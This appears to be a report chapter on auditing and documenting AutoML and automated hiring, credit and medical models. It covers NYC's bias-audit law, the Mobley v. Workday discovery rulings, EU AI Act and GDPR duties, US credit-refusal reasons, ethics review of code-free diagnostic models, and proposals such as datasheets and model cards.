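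According to Cooley's *NYC Releases FAQ on City's AEDT Law* (2023), a vendor may arrange an audit of its own tool, but the employer remains responsible for ensuring that one took place before using the tool. The city sets no requirements for test data or statistical significance and leaves both to the auditor.

An employer that built a hiring model on an AutoML platform would already hold the applications and could save the scores, so it would not need a vendor's permission to share them. But it could not pool data with other employers, because no one else would use its custom model, and before the model's first use there would be no past decisions to examine. The first audit would therefore probably have to rely on test data, for which the city has no standards.

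### What auditors encountered

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, mostly people who offered audits or related services, between July 2023 and January 2024. Getting data was a common difficulty. The law places duties on the employer, not the vendor, but the vendor often holds the records, so the employer and auditor have to persuade it to share them. One interviewee described being "aggressive with the vendor" to get the data. Two others said non-disclosure agreements between vendors and their customers had blocked access. Auditors often had to work through an API or a database that exposed only part of the data.

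Customers also caused difficulties. Some employers had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity and wrongly concluded that their tools could not be biased. The city forbids auditors to infer these attributes, but interviewees reported that the practice continued, often using applicants' names. One client with no data on gender assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the US population is. An interviewee also warned that someone acting in bad faith could easily choose the rows of a dataset that gave the best results.

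The interviewees also disagreed about the auditor's role. Some advised clients on reducing bias, while others thought advising was incompatible with independence. In a few early audits, another department of the employer's own company did the work. Not every auditor with published work agreed to an interview, so the study may miss some practices. The missing demographic records are the more relevant finding for AutoML customers, since no platform can provide demographic data that the customer never collected.

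### The audits that employers published

Few audits have appeared. Groves and colleagues found 19 in the law's first six months, including five from vendors, whom the law does not require to publish anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues searched employers' websites and found 13 distinct audit reports, according to Gerchick and colleagues. Wright, Muenster and colleagues called the situation "null compliance" because a missing audit does not prove a breach. The employer may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may not use such a tool.

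Gerchick and colleagues assembled the largest collection of audits, 116 in 44 reports that appeared between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The search took hundreds of hours because the city kept no public register that they knew of, and some employers or auditors replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address.

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers could not tell which kind the rest used. At least one audit used randomly generated applicant scores, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. Such audits provide no evidence about how a tool treats real applicants.

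Pooling data made other audit reports hard to interpret. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the hiring-software vendor HireVue, and these audits appeared to contain results from the same analyses. Readers often could not tell how much of an audit concerned the employer that posted it.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Missing data could make the true figures considerably worse, since 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has $n$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $s$, and another $x$ applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate $SR$ lies somewhere in the range

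$$\frac{s}{n+x} \;\le\; SR \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Suppose a tool selected 400 of 1,000 men and 360 of 1,000 women, for an impact ratio of 0.90, and that 300 more applicants did not state their sex. If all 300 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 360/1,300, or 28%. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 660/1,300, or 51%. With the men's rate held at 40%, the impact ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.27.

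If all the missing applicants belonged to one group, which the researchers consider unlikely, 70% of the published ratios could fall below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure was 28%.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino reached similar conclusions while developing audit software, as they report in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025). They work for Eticas.ai, which sells such audits and so has an interest in stricter rules. The demographic breakdowns in some published audits led them to suspect that the data did not come from New York. They recommend that audits use only data from the past 12 months and from hiring relevant to the city.

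They also object to a rule that lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders are about 0.04% of the city's population, so most audits could omit them. Removing the exemption would at least show how many of them applied, although the group's ratios would be very uncertain. Their broader criticism is that a model's selection rates do not show who got the job after human interviews.

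### Weak enforcement

In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, who audits public agencies, criticised the city's enforcement of the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and found inaccurate compliance reviews. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the comptroller's team examined 32 companies and identified 17 possible breaches, whereas the city had found one.

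According to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), the department had trouble spotting violations when employers ignored both the duty to disclose their use of AI and the duty to post an audit. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. DCI conducts these bias audits and would benefit from more demand for them.

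Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators examine a small random sample of audited systems in depth. The regulator would run each system with the developer and auditor present to check that the submitted data matched how the system behaves. This could expose invented or carefully selected data, but it would not find employers that never had an audit.

### Biased tools that look fair on average

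A 2026 Stanford study shows that even an honest calculation can miss discrimination. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports that the study followed 3.4 million people who submitted 4 million applications for 1,700 positions, all screened by one vendor's software. When each position was analyzed separately, 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for a position where the tool failed the four-fifths test for their group. This did not show in the figures for all positions combined.

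Suppose a tool screens for a warehouse job and a finance job, and each attracts 500 Black and 500 white applicants.

| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 300 (60%) | 200 (40%) | 0.67, against white applicants |
| Finance | 100 (20%) | 200 (40%) | 0.50, against Black applicants |
| Both | 400 (40%) | 400 (40%) | 1.00 |

An audit of the combined data would find perfect equality, but a Black applicant for the finance job is half as likely to succeed as a white one. Local Law 144 allows auditors to combine data this way. Examining every job separately makes false alarms more likely, especially for jobs with far fewer applications than the study's average of about 2,350.

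The researchers were particularly worried that one vendor's errors could affect people at many employers. That concern applies less directly to AutoML, because each customer trains a separate model, but the averaging problem applies fully. A lender that uses one model for car loans and mortgages could have equal approval rates across groups overall but large gaps between groups for each type of loan.

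### Who holds the evidence in *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit against Workday, which sells human-resources software, shows how evidence of discrimination can be divided between companies. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued in 2023 after employers that used Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions, and no court has found that its tools discriminated.

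The case concerns three Workday features. Candidate Skills Match compares an applicant's skills with a job's requirements, Spotlight rates how well an application fits, and Fetch suggests possible candidates to recruiters. Workday obtained Spotlight and Fetch when it bought HiredScore in 2024.

Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains why Mobley could sue the vendor, Workday. The court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, but it found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their usual task of rejecting and advancing candidates, which could make Workday their agent. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* reports that in June 2026 Judge Rita Lin also allowed claims to proceed under California law, which can make Workday directly liable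 for its part in screening applicants. Workday could therefore be liable for the kind of tool that New York's law makes the employer responsible for auditing.

To test for disparate impact, the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* need to know who applied, which groups they belonged to and what happened to their applications. In an order of 19 May 2025, the Northern District of California noted that Mobley had requested "all applicant flow data" for several companies. Workday answered that it did not own the data and that handing it over might violate privacy laws. The court asked both sides for fuller arguments.

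On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler declined to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Federal rules require parties to produce material under their control, which here meant material that Workday had a legal right to obtain on demand. Favro, in *AI Governance*, explains that Workday's contracts treated customers' data as confidential and let customers go to court to prevent disclosure. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) adds that the contracts gave customers ownership of the data. Employers may still have to produce their records if the plaintiffs subpoena them, but some that had received subpoenas argued that the plaintiffs should get the data from Workday.

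Beeler also refused the plaintiffs access to Workday's bias tests. She accepted that attorney-client privilege covered the tests, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday's public mention of its bias testing did not oblige it to reveal the results. According to PYMNTS's summary of another law firm's account, Workday did have to produce historical data behind its bias audits, though this may be different data from the privileged tests. Beeler did order Workday to produce demographic reports about its own workforce, because it uses the same tools in its own hiring.

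Not every gap in the evidence results from secrecy. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, the Northern District of California recorded in an order of 14 January 2026 that the plaintiffs were still waiting for bias-audit documents. The court also referred to evidence "strongly suggesting" that their lawyers had neglected to pursue discovery for seven months. Separately, it required Workday to list the customers that had switched on HiredScore's AI features, HR Dive reports.

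The court is still some way from deciding whether anyone suffered discrimination. In May 2025, it provisionally allowed people over 40 to join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to split up that group and to reject proposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports from the filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

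Workday also points to declarations from people who applied to 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. Applicants reported rejection or silence from both kinds of employer. This shows that people can be turned down without these tools, but not whether the tools made rejection more likely for some groups. Comparing rejection rates would require the employers' records.

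The evidence would be divided differently if rejected borrowers sued a lender over its AutoML model. The lender would hold the applications, the training table and its own decisions. If a court applied Beeler's test, the lender might also have to produce code, logs and candidate models that it had a right to download from the platform. It would probably not control the vendor's search software. The ruling on privilege could also help the lender if its lawyers had directed its bias tests, but that ruling does not bind other courts because a magistrate judge made it.

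### When an AutoML customer becomes the provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets stricter rules for AI systems with high-risk purposes, including most systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. The main duties fall on the provider. Article 3 defines a provider as someone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under their own name, including for their own use.

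A lender that trains a credit model on an AutoML platform and uses it in the EU would therefore appear to be the provider, even though the vendor's software did most of the modelling. A lender that instead subscribed to a ready-made credit score would normally be a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system. Under Article 25, a company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a general system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A vendor could thus sell AutoML for any kind of prediction without becoming the provider of each customer's credit model.

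The lender must prepare technical documentation before using the system and keep it for ten years. Annex IV lists the contents, several of which depend on steps that an AutoML platform carries out:

| What the lender must document | Where it could find the information |
|---|---|
| Third-party tools and how it used them | Its account settings and the vendor's documentation |
| Main design choices and what the system optimises | The chosen target and metric, and any record of the search |
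| Origin, selection and cleaning of the training data | Its own records and the platform's transformation code |
| System structure and computing resources | Training logs, code or an exported model |
| Test results, including possible discriminatory effects | Tests it runs itself or obtains from the platform |

An Azure customer could take much of the modelling information from the generated code. A customer of Google's standard service would have to export the search log before Google deletes it. The list requires an account of the trade-offs the provider made to comply with the Act, so a fairer candidate model could be relevant if the lender considered and rejected it. The list does not explicitly require a record of every rejected candidate.

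Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools, components and services to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. This duty does not extend to most free and open-source tools. One of the Act's recitals mentions suppliers involved in model training, testing and evaluation, which describes an AutoML vendor well, but it also protects suppliers' trade secrets. The lender can therefore ask the vendor to explain how the platform filled in missing incomes, but it has no clear right to the search's source code.

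Providers of credit and hiring systems normally assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor. Regulators can inspect the documentation and the training, validation and test data, but they can obtain source code only when they need it to assess compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. Rejected applicants have no general right to read the technical file, although Article 86 entitles them to an explanation of the system's role in some significant decisions.

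These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. That year's Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. European data protection law already gives rejected applicants a right to an explanation.

### Trade secrets and the right to an explanation

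The EU's highest court considered this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet suggested that she could not afford it. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached this result, but it resisted giving details, arguing in part that they were trade secrets.

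The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court held that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn a person's data into a particular result. A mathematical formula is not enough if an ordinary person could not understand it. The Court suggested that an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the outcome might be enough.

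A company cannot refuse the request simply by claiming that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. It must submit the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides and may still decide against giving the applicant access. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded access when it would endanger a business secret.

The judgment concerned a credit assessment company rather than an AutoML platform, but the same right would apply to an EU lender that let its AutoML model decide applications automatically. By querying the model, the lender might find that an applicant would have fallen below the 8% cut-off with €3,000 less debt. That would not show why the platform had chosen the model, but the Court did not require companies to explain the search for alternatives.

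### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to explain credit refusals. Its implementing rule, Regulation B, generally requires a lender to notify an applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The lender must either give its specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The regulation's commentary says the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, even when their connection to creditworthiness is not obvious.

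In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated that lenders could not excuse themselves from giving accurate reasons because an algorithm was too complicated to understand. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned them not to pick the nearest item from a sample checklist if that item did not reflect the real reason. The circulars interpreted existing law and did not create the duty. The CFPB has since withdrawn much of its older guidance, so lenders can more safely rely on Regulation B and its commentary. The 2026 changes that removed disparate impact from the regulation left the duty to give reasons in place.

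A lender can comply easily with a traditional scorecard that adds points for income, debt and payment history. The commentary describes two possible methods. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who narrowly qualified, or with the average for all applicants. The lender then gives as its reasons the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average.

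An AutoML ensemble usually has no such points, so a lender might use the individual applicant's Shapley values instead. The result also depends on the comparison group. A person's low income might appear to be the main reason when the lender compares them with all applicants. If the lender compares them with people who narrowly qualified, many of whom also had low incomes, the main reason might be existing debt.

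Data preparation can make an explanation inaccurate even when it is calculated correctly. If an applicant leaves the income field blank and the platform fills in $42,000, the Shapley values might show income as a reason for refusal. A letter saying "insufficient income" would be misleading, because the lender never knew the applicant's income. To avoid this, the lender needs to know how the platform treats blanks.

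## Ethical review of AutoML models in medicine and research

Courts and regulators mostly examine a model after it has affected somebody, but an ethical review happens earlier, while a hospital or research team can still change or drop its plan. Medicine is a useful case because doctors with no programming experience have built many diagnostic models on commercial AutoML platforms. Many of these are image classifiers, which sort X-rays or photographs of the eye into categories such as "fracture" and "no fracture". Researchers call this approach code-free deep learning because the platform trains a many-layered neural network without the user writing any code.

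A research ethics committee decides whether a study involving patients or their data may go ahead. Some hospitals also have a board that decides whether staff may use an AI model in patient care.

### What a committee has to decide

The purpose of a model determines which errors matter most. *Clinician-Led Code-Free Deep Learning for Detecting Papilledema and Pseudopapilledema* (Shenoy, Samra and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained at University Hospitals of Leicester in England to grade papilledema, a swelling at the back of the eye caused by high pressure in the skull. The models from Amazon and Medic Mind both had an F1 score of 0.79. F1 combines recall, the share of real cases a model finds, with precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. Amazon's model found 92% of severe cases, but 31% of its alarms were false. Medic Mind's raised no false alarms but found only 65%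 of severe cases. Amazon's model would be safer for deciding who needs to see a specialist the same day, but a committee could not tell that from the F1 score.

Consent is more complicated when a vendor hosts the AutoML process, because the hospital has to send it patients' data. Thirunavukarasu, Elangovan and colleagues (2023), in *Democratizing Artificial Intelligence Imaging Analysis With Automated Machine Learning*, warn that privacy rules may forbid sharing this data with a commercial platform. They add that a cloud service may be more secure than the hospital's own computers, but that using one for sensitive data requires explicit ethical approval. The ethics committee would have to check the contract to learn where the vendor stores the images, when it deletes them and whether it may use them to improve its own products.

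To anticipate harm to particular groups, a committee needs separate results for each. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (2025) describes a model, not built with AutoML, that predicts deaths among hospital patients. The study used records of 143,049 people at seven Toronto-area hospitals. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above one who does not, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.87 for patients with infections but 0.77 for those with tumours. Performance also varied with age but not with sex, so a committee that saw results only by sex would have missed the groups for which the model performed worse. If a hosted platform reports only overall scores, the hospital has to calculate results for each group itself, which requires a prediction for every patient.

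Human oversight depends on what the doctor can see. The platforms in the Leicester study returned a confidence score for each category but had no built-in saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. A doctor who disagreed with a score of 0.80 would have nothing else to examine. *Applying the Model for Assessing the Value of AI (MAS-AI) Framework* (2025), which assesses a surgical scheduling project in Italy, warns that opaque algorithms can also obscure who is responsible for an error and make it harder for people to consent to a decision or contest it. If a hosted model makes an error, the hospital, the doctor who trained the model and the vendor could each blame another unless they have agreed in advance who is responsible for what.

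Finally, the committee has to decide when the hospital must stop using the model, for example if the model finds fewer than 85% of fractures in any three-month period. The hospital can check this itself if it records the true diagnoses, but it depends on the vendor to tell it when the service changes. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues point out that a hospital may deploy only the version of a model that the regulator accepted. *Code-Free AutoML for Binary Classification of Fractured and Non-fractured Bone Radiographs* (Bachir, Nawathey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's image service did not show users a version identifier in August 2026.

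There appear to be no studies of how ethics committees review AutoML projects. The nearest evidence concerns AI in general. In *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight* (2026), members of Tanzanian research ethics committees said that most committees relied on national guidelines, which did not explicitly cover some issues that AI raises. They had to use their own judgement. *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics* (2025) cites a 2017 review that listed 106 ethics courses, none of which offered targeted training on AI in healthcare. The paper adds that the EU's ethics appraisal scheme lists AI-related concerns without explaining how to evaluate an applicant's answers. Neither paper shows whether a committee would reject a project because a vendor withheld information.

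### The first models that doctors built

Livia Faes and colleagues published an early test in 2019. According to Health Imaging's *Non-experts can create AI to classify radiology images*, two doctors with no deep learning experience spent ten hours studying the basics and then built their own models. *Automated Deep Learning in Healthcare* reports that they used Google's AutoML platform and five public image sets, including chest X-rays, skin lesions and two types of eye scan. The models did well at choosing between two categories but worse on images from other sources.

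*Code-free deep learning for multi-modality medical image classification* (Korot, Guan and colleagues, 2021) compared six platforms on four sets of medical images. The average F1 scores, out of 100, were 93.9 for Amazon, 92.0 for Google, 90.7 for Medic Mind, 88.6 for Microsoft, 74.2 for Clarifai and 72.0 for Apple. A hospital's choice of vendor could therefore affect accuracy considerably.

Santomartino, Hafezi-Nejad and colleagues (2023), in *Code-free deep learning platforms for chest radiograph analysis*, tested products from the same six vendors on chest X-rays and were more critical. The models performed poorly on outside data, and the platforms did not disclose the type of network or its settings. The researchers could not obtain the raw prediction for each image, which they would have needed to compare groups of patients. They concluded that the platforms were not yet suitable for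 diagnosing chest X-rays.

Other models lost less accuracy on outside data. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* (Wong, O’Byrne and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google model for diabetic eye screening that was 97% accurate on both its original data and outside data. Another Google model identified the stages of cataract surgery in videos. Its accuracy fell only from 96% to 93% on outside videos, but its precision fell from 81% to 54%, so a committee shown only the accuracy would have missed most of the decline.

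A platform's own test can also be badly wrong. In *Code-free machine learning for classification of central nervous system histopathology images* (2023), researchers trained models on two platforms to separate tissue images with odd accession numbers from those with even ones. Accession numbers are filing numbers unrelated to disease, so a sound test should have shown about 50% accuracy. Both platforms predicted around 80%, but tests on outside images showed that the true accuracy was much lower.

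### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*Cardiovascular risk assessment enhanced by automated machine learning in a multi-phase study* (Bibi, Schaffert and colleagues, 2025) is the best-documented recent example. It used DataRobot to train models on data from 3,316 heart patients recruited for an earlier German study between 1997 and 2000, then tested them on 423 patients from a clinic in Mannheim. A medical ethics committee reviewed the new study separately, although the original study already had approval. DataRobot displayed the processing steps behind each selected model as a diagram, and the researchers reported how the platform handled missing values.

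The AUCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.84 in the original data and from 0.65 to 0.81 at the clinic. The 0.65 is puzzling because the researchers say they excluded models that scored below 0.70 at the clinic. AUC also does not show whether a model predicts a disease too often. The model for coronary artery disease predicted it in 362 of the 423 clinic patients (86%), but only about half of the patients in the clinic's training data had it. If that share holds for the whole clinic, at least 140 patients received a false positive. In the original study, 78% of patients had the disease, which may explain why the model predicted it so often.

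The Leicester researchers had images of 289 patients and made sure no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. They calculated their own measures from the platforms' confidence scores, so they could have compared patient groups if these were large enough, but they reported no such comparison. They did not test the models on outside data. Their paper gives the AUC of Amazon's severity model as 0.90 in the summary and 0.94 in the results.

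Bachir and colleagues' fracture study tested Google's model on only 42 images, too few to establish much about its performance. The model correctly classified 77% of fractured bones and 97% of the others. The researchers had kept only these percentages and did not try to reconstruct the counts. The only whole numbers that fit are 10 of 13 fractures and 28 of 29 other images, which also give the reported overall score of 90.5%. The model missed three fractures, and with so few cases its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 92%.

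Vendor secrecy caused only some of the gaps in that study. Google did not reveal the network's structure or whether the training compensated for the smaller number of fractures. But the public dataset also lacked ages, patient identifiers and details of which bones it showed. Even with every detail of Google's software, the researchers could not have compared age groups or ruled out that one patient's images were in both the training and test sets.

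*Code-Free Automated Machine Learning for Referable Glaucoma Classification From Retinal Fundus Photographs* (Bachir, Bachir and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 954 images. The model found 91% of the eyes that needed referral for glaucoma and correctly cleared 94% of the others. Its precision, the share of flagged eyes that needed referral, was 92.5%. Half of the images showed eyes that needed referral, far more than in ordinary screening. If 2,000 people attended screening and 100 of them needed referral, a model with the same error rates would find 91 of them and raise 114 false alarms, giving a precision of 44%.

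Near-perfect scores need the same caution. *Code-Free Classification of Pediatric Pneumonia on Chest Radiographs* (2026) reports an average precision of 0.999 for a Google model, but the model was evaluated only on images from the same collection as its training data.

The table covers the studies with the most information. A question mark means that the answer is unclear.

| Study | Platform | Results by patient group | Outside data | Export | Reproducibility |
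|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faes and colleagues, 2019 | Google | ? | Yes, weaker results | ? | ? |
| Korot and colleagues, 2021 | Six platforms | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Santomartino and colleagues, 2023 | Six platforms | Limited by missing raw predictions | Yes, poor results | No separate model supplied | Limited |
| Bibi and colleagues, 2025 | DataRobot | ? | Yes | ? | Processing steps visible, ten repeat runs |
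| Shenoy and colleagues, 2026 | Amazon, Google, Medic Mind | Not reported | No | ? | Limited by hidden network designs |
| Bachir and colleagues, fractures | Google | Impossible with this dataset | No | Hosted, no export reported | Not exactly |
| Bachir and colleagues, glaucoma | Google | Not reported | No | Hosted, no export reported | Not exactly |

Vendors differed in whether they let users export models. In 2023, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues reported that Medic Mind allowed export and Amazon did not. Google and Microsoft allowed it only to "edge devices", such as phones, that run a model locally.

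Outside validation is also rare beyond imaging. *Methodological Approaches to and Reported Performance of Applications of Automated Machine Learning* (2026), a review of models that predict diabetes, found that only a few studies tested their models on outside or newly collected data, and that performance sometimes fell when they did.

### What the reporting guidelines require

A committee can compare an application with TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist for studies of medical prediction models. Collins, Moons and colleagues developed it by surveying researchers, clinicians and other experts, and consulting members of the public (*TRIPOD+AI statement*, 2024). The table shows who could supply the information for some of the items most relevant to AutoML.

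| Item | Information required | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| 3b | Purpose and intended users | Customer |
| 7 | Data preparation, and whether it was similar across groups | Customer for its own steps, vendor for automatic ones |
| 12c | Type of model, how it was built and tuned | Vendor, unless the platform shows it |
| 13 | Any correction for a rare outcome | Vendor, if the correction is automatic |
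| 14 | Any methods used to make the model fairer | Customer for its own methods, vendor for built-in ones |
| 17 | Ethical approval and consent | Customer |
| 18f | Availability of the analysis code | Customer for its own code, vendor for the rest |
| 22 | Enough detail for others to run and test the model | Customer, if the vendor allows export or outside access |
| 23a | Performance with margins of error, including for key groups | Customer, if it has the predictions and knows the groups |
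| 27b | Expertise that users need | Customer |

A study can follow TRIPOD+AI without disclosing how its model works. Under item 22, authors can provide access through an API and should state whether the model is proprietary. They should also say when they do not know something. Bachir and colleagues can therefore meet part of the standard by listing what Google withheld, but a committee that needs the missing information still lacks it. Collins and colleagues emphasise that the checklist covers reporting and does not measure a study's quality.

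A companion tool, PROBAST+AI, does assess quality. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* (2026) explains that it has 34 questions, 16 on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they evaluated it. The questions cover the patients and data, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis. A customer can usually describe its patients, define the outcome and justify the size of its test without help. But it may need the vendor to explain how the platform filled in missing values or kept the model from fitting quirks of its training data.

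Reviewers can answer a PROBAST+AI question with "no information", according to *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, and such answers can leave part of a study rated "unclear". The rating is the same whether a vendor refused to disclose something or a researcher forgot to report it. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* (2026) used the older version of the tool, partly because poor reporting would have dominated the results of the new one. A committee has an advantage over these reviewers because it can ask the applicant for missing information before approving the project.

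### Whether validation can replace an explanation

Some people argue that a model does not need an explanation if it has performed well in careful tests. Medicine already uses drugs because they worked in trials, even though nobody fully understands their mechanisms. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues note that many AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration lack explainability. They also warn that saliency maps can mislead, so requiring one could give an ethics committee false confidence. On this view, the committee should ask for large tests on outside patients and worry less about how the vendor's software chose the model.

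This argument is persuasive for groups that the hospital has tested in sufficient numbers. If a model finds 95% of fractures in 2,000 elderly patients with fractures, a committee has good evidence about elderly patients at similar hospitals, even if it cannot inspect the network. But the evidence does not necessarily extend to other patients. "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model" (Van Calster et al., 2023) argues that a model's performance varies between patient populations and over time.

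Overall scores can hide a complete failure in a small group. A model that finds 95% of cases among 98% of patients and none among the other 2% still finds 93% overall, assuming the disease is equally common in both groups. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) reports a smaller gap in software that outlines skin lesions. The outlines scored 0.904 on light skin and 0.744 on dark skin, where 1 is a perfect match with the correct outline. If 95% of the test images had shown light skin, the average would have been 0.896. If none had shown dark skin, an ethics committee would have had no figure showing the gap.

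Looking inside an image model would help only partly. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) examined networks trained to detect disease. The researchers left the feature-extracting part of each network unchanged, trained a new final step to predict patients' age, race or sex, and found that the features contained a lot of this information. A customer that can only query a hosted model could not run this test. Even a positive result would show only that the model could treat groups differently, not which group it would fail.

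An explanation can be more useful when the inputs have a clear meaning, as in Bibi and colleagues' model for coronary artery disease. Its most influential input was whether the patient took statins, cholesterol-lowering drugs that doctors often prescribe to people who have the disease or a high risk of it. The model may therefore have relied partly on an earlier doctor's judgement, and it could underestimate the risk for people who rarely see a doctor and have never been prescribed statins. Testing on the Mannheim clinic's patients could not reveal this problem because they, like the patients in the original study, were already in specialist care. A committee could anticipate it from the list of influential inputs and a description of how each group was recruited.

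If a group is missing from the tests, a committee could approve the model only for patients like those already tested, although everyone else would then lose any benefit the model offers. It could also ask the hospital to run the model without showing doctors the predictions until the model had made predictions for enough patients from the missing group. The hospital would have to record each patient's group and eventual diagnosis. The vendor would have to let the hospital save every prediction, but would not have to reveal how its software works.

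## Documentation and access proposed as remedies

Most proposals for making AI models easier to audit depend on somebody keeping the right records. Under some, companies would document how they built a model and whom they tested it on, while others would give auditors direct access to the models and logs. On an AutoML platform, the vendor and the customer each know only part of how the model was built, so neither can complete most of this documentation alone.

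### What each document records and who can complete it

Electronic components come with datasheets that list their properties, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for data. A dataset's creators would answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, how they will distribute it and who will maintain it.

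The lender could answer most of these questions about its loan table, but no vendor could. If asked whether any information is missing and why, the lender could explain that incomes are blank mostly for people who are paid in cash. If asked whether the data is a sample of something larger, it could say that the table covers only applicants it approved. The lender would need the vendor's help only to answer questions about the cleaning that the platform does automatically.

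Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in datasheets, because answering the questions is supposed to make people think about what they are doing. They recommend reading the questions before collecting any data. A lender with a table of old loans is too late to do that, and some of the staff who recorded the loans may have left. Gebru and colleagues also state that a datasheet does not verify what a dataset contains, so an auditor would still have to look at the table.

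In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which document models as datasheets document data. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) explains that developers had until then mostly compared models by their scores on a whole test set. A model card adds separate results for each relevant group and for combinations of groups, such as older women. It also describes the model's intended use, its training and test data, the cut-offs applied to its scores, and any ethical concerns. Developers who cannot describe the training data in full should at least report the distribution of groups within it, according to the template reproduced in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025).

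Mitchell and colleagues wanted people to use these cards to compare candidate models on fairness as well as accuracy. To do that, an AutoML customer would need results by group for every serious candidate, not just a card for the final model. The lender can calculate these results itself if it can get each candidate's predictions from the platform and knows the applicants' groups.

The company that supplies an AI service also writes its FactSheet. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) models these documents on manufacturers' declarations that their own products meet a standard. The researchers worked at IBM, which sells such services. A FactSheet covers the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage (the history of its data, models and versions). From the lineage, an auditor should be able to find out which version was running on a given day, and how often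 and why the supplier had retrained it. The supplier can add test results later but cannot remove old ones, and must issue a new version of the FactSheet whenever the service changes.

A supplier may keep its algorithm secret for competitive reasons, but Arnold and colleagues say it should still name the general type of algorithm and provide sample outputs with explanations. They do not think suppliers should choose their own metrics and test conditions, because a supplier could pick the ones that make its product look good.

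The broadest of the proposals, reviewability, covers the whole decision-making process. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, based it on English administrative law. When English courts review a public body's decision, they mostly ask whether the body followed a proper process, not whether it reached the right result. Cobbe and colleagues divide automated decision-making into twelve steps, from buying the software and defining the problem to auditing the results and disclosing records. At each step, an organisation should work out who might later demand an explanation and keep the records needed to give one.

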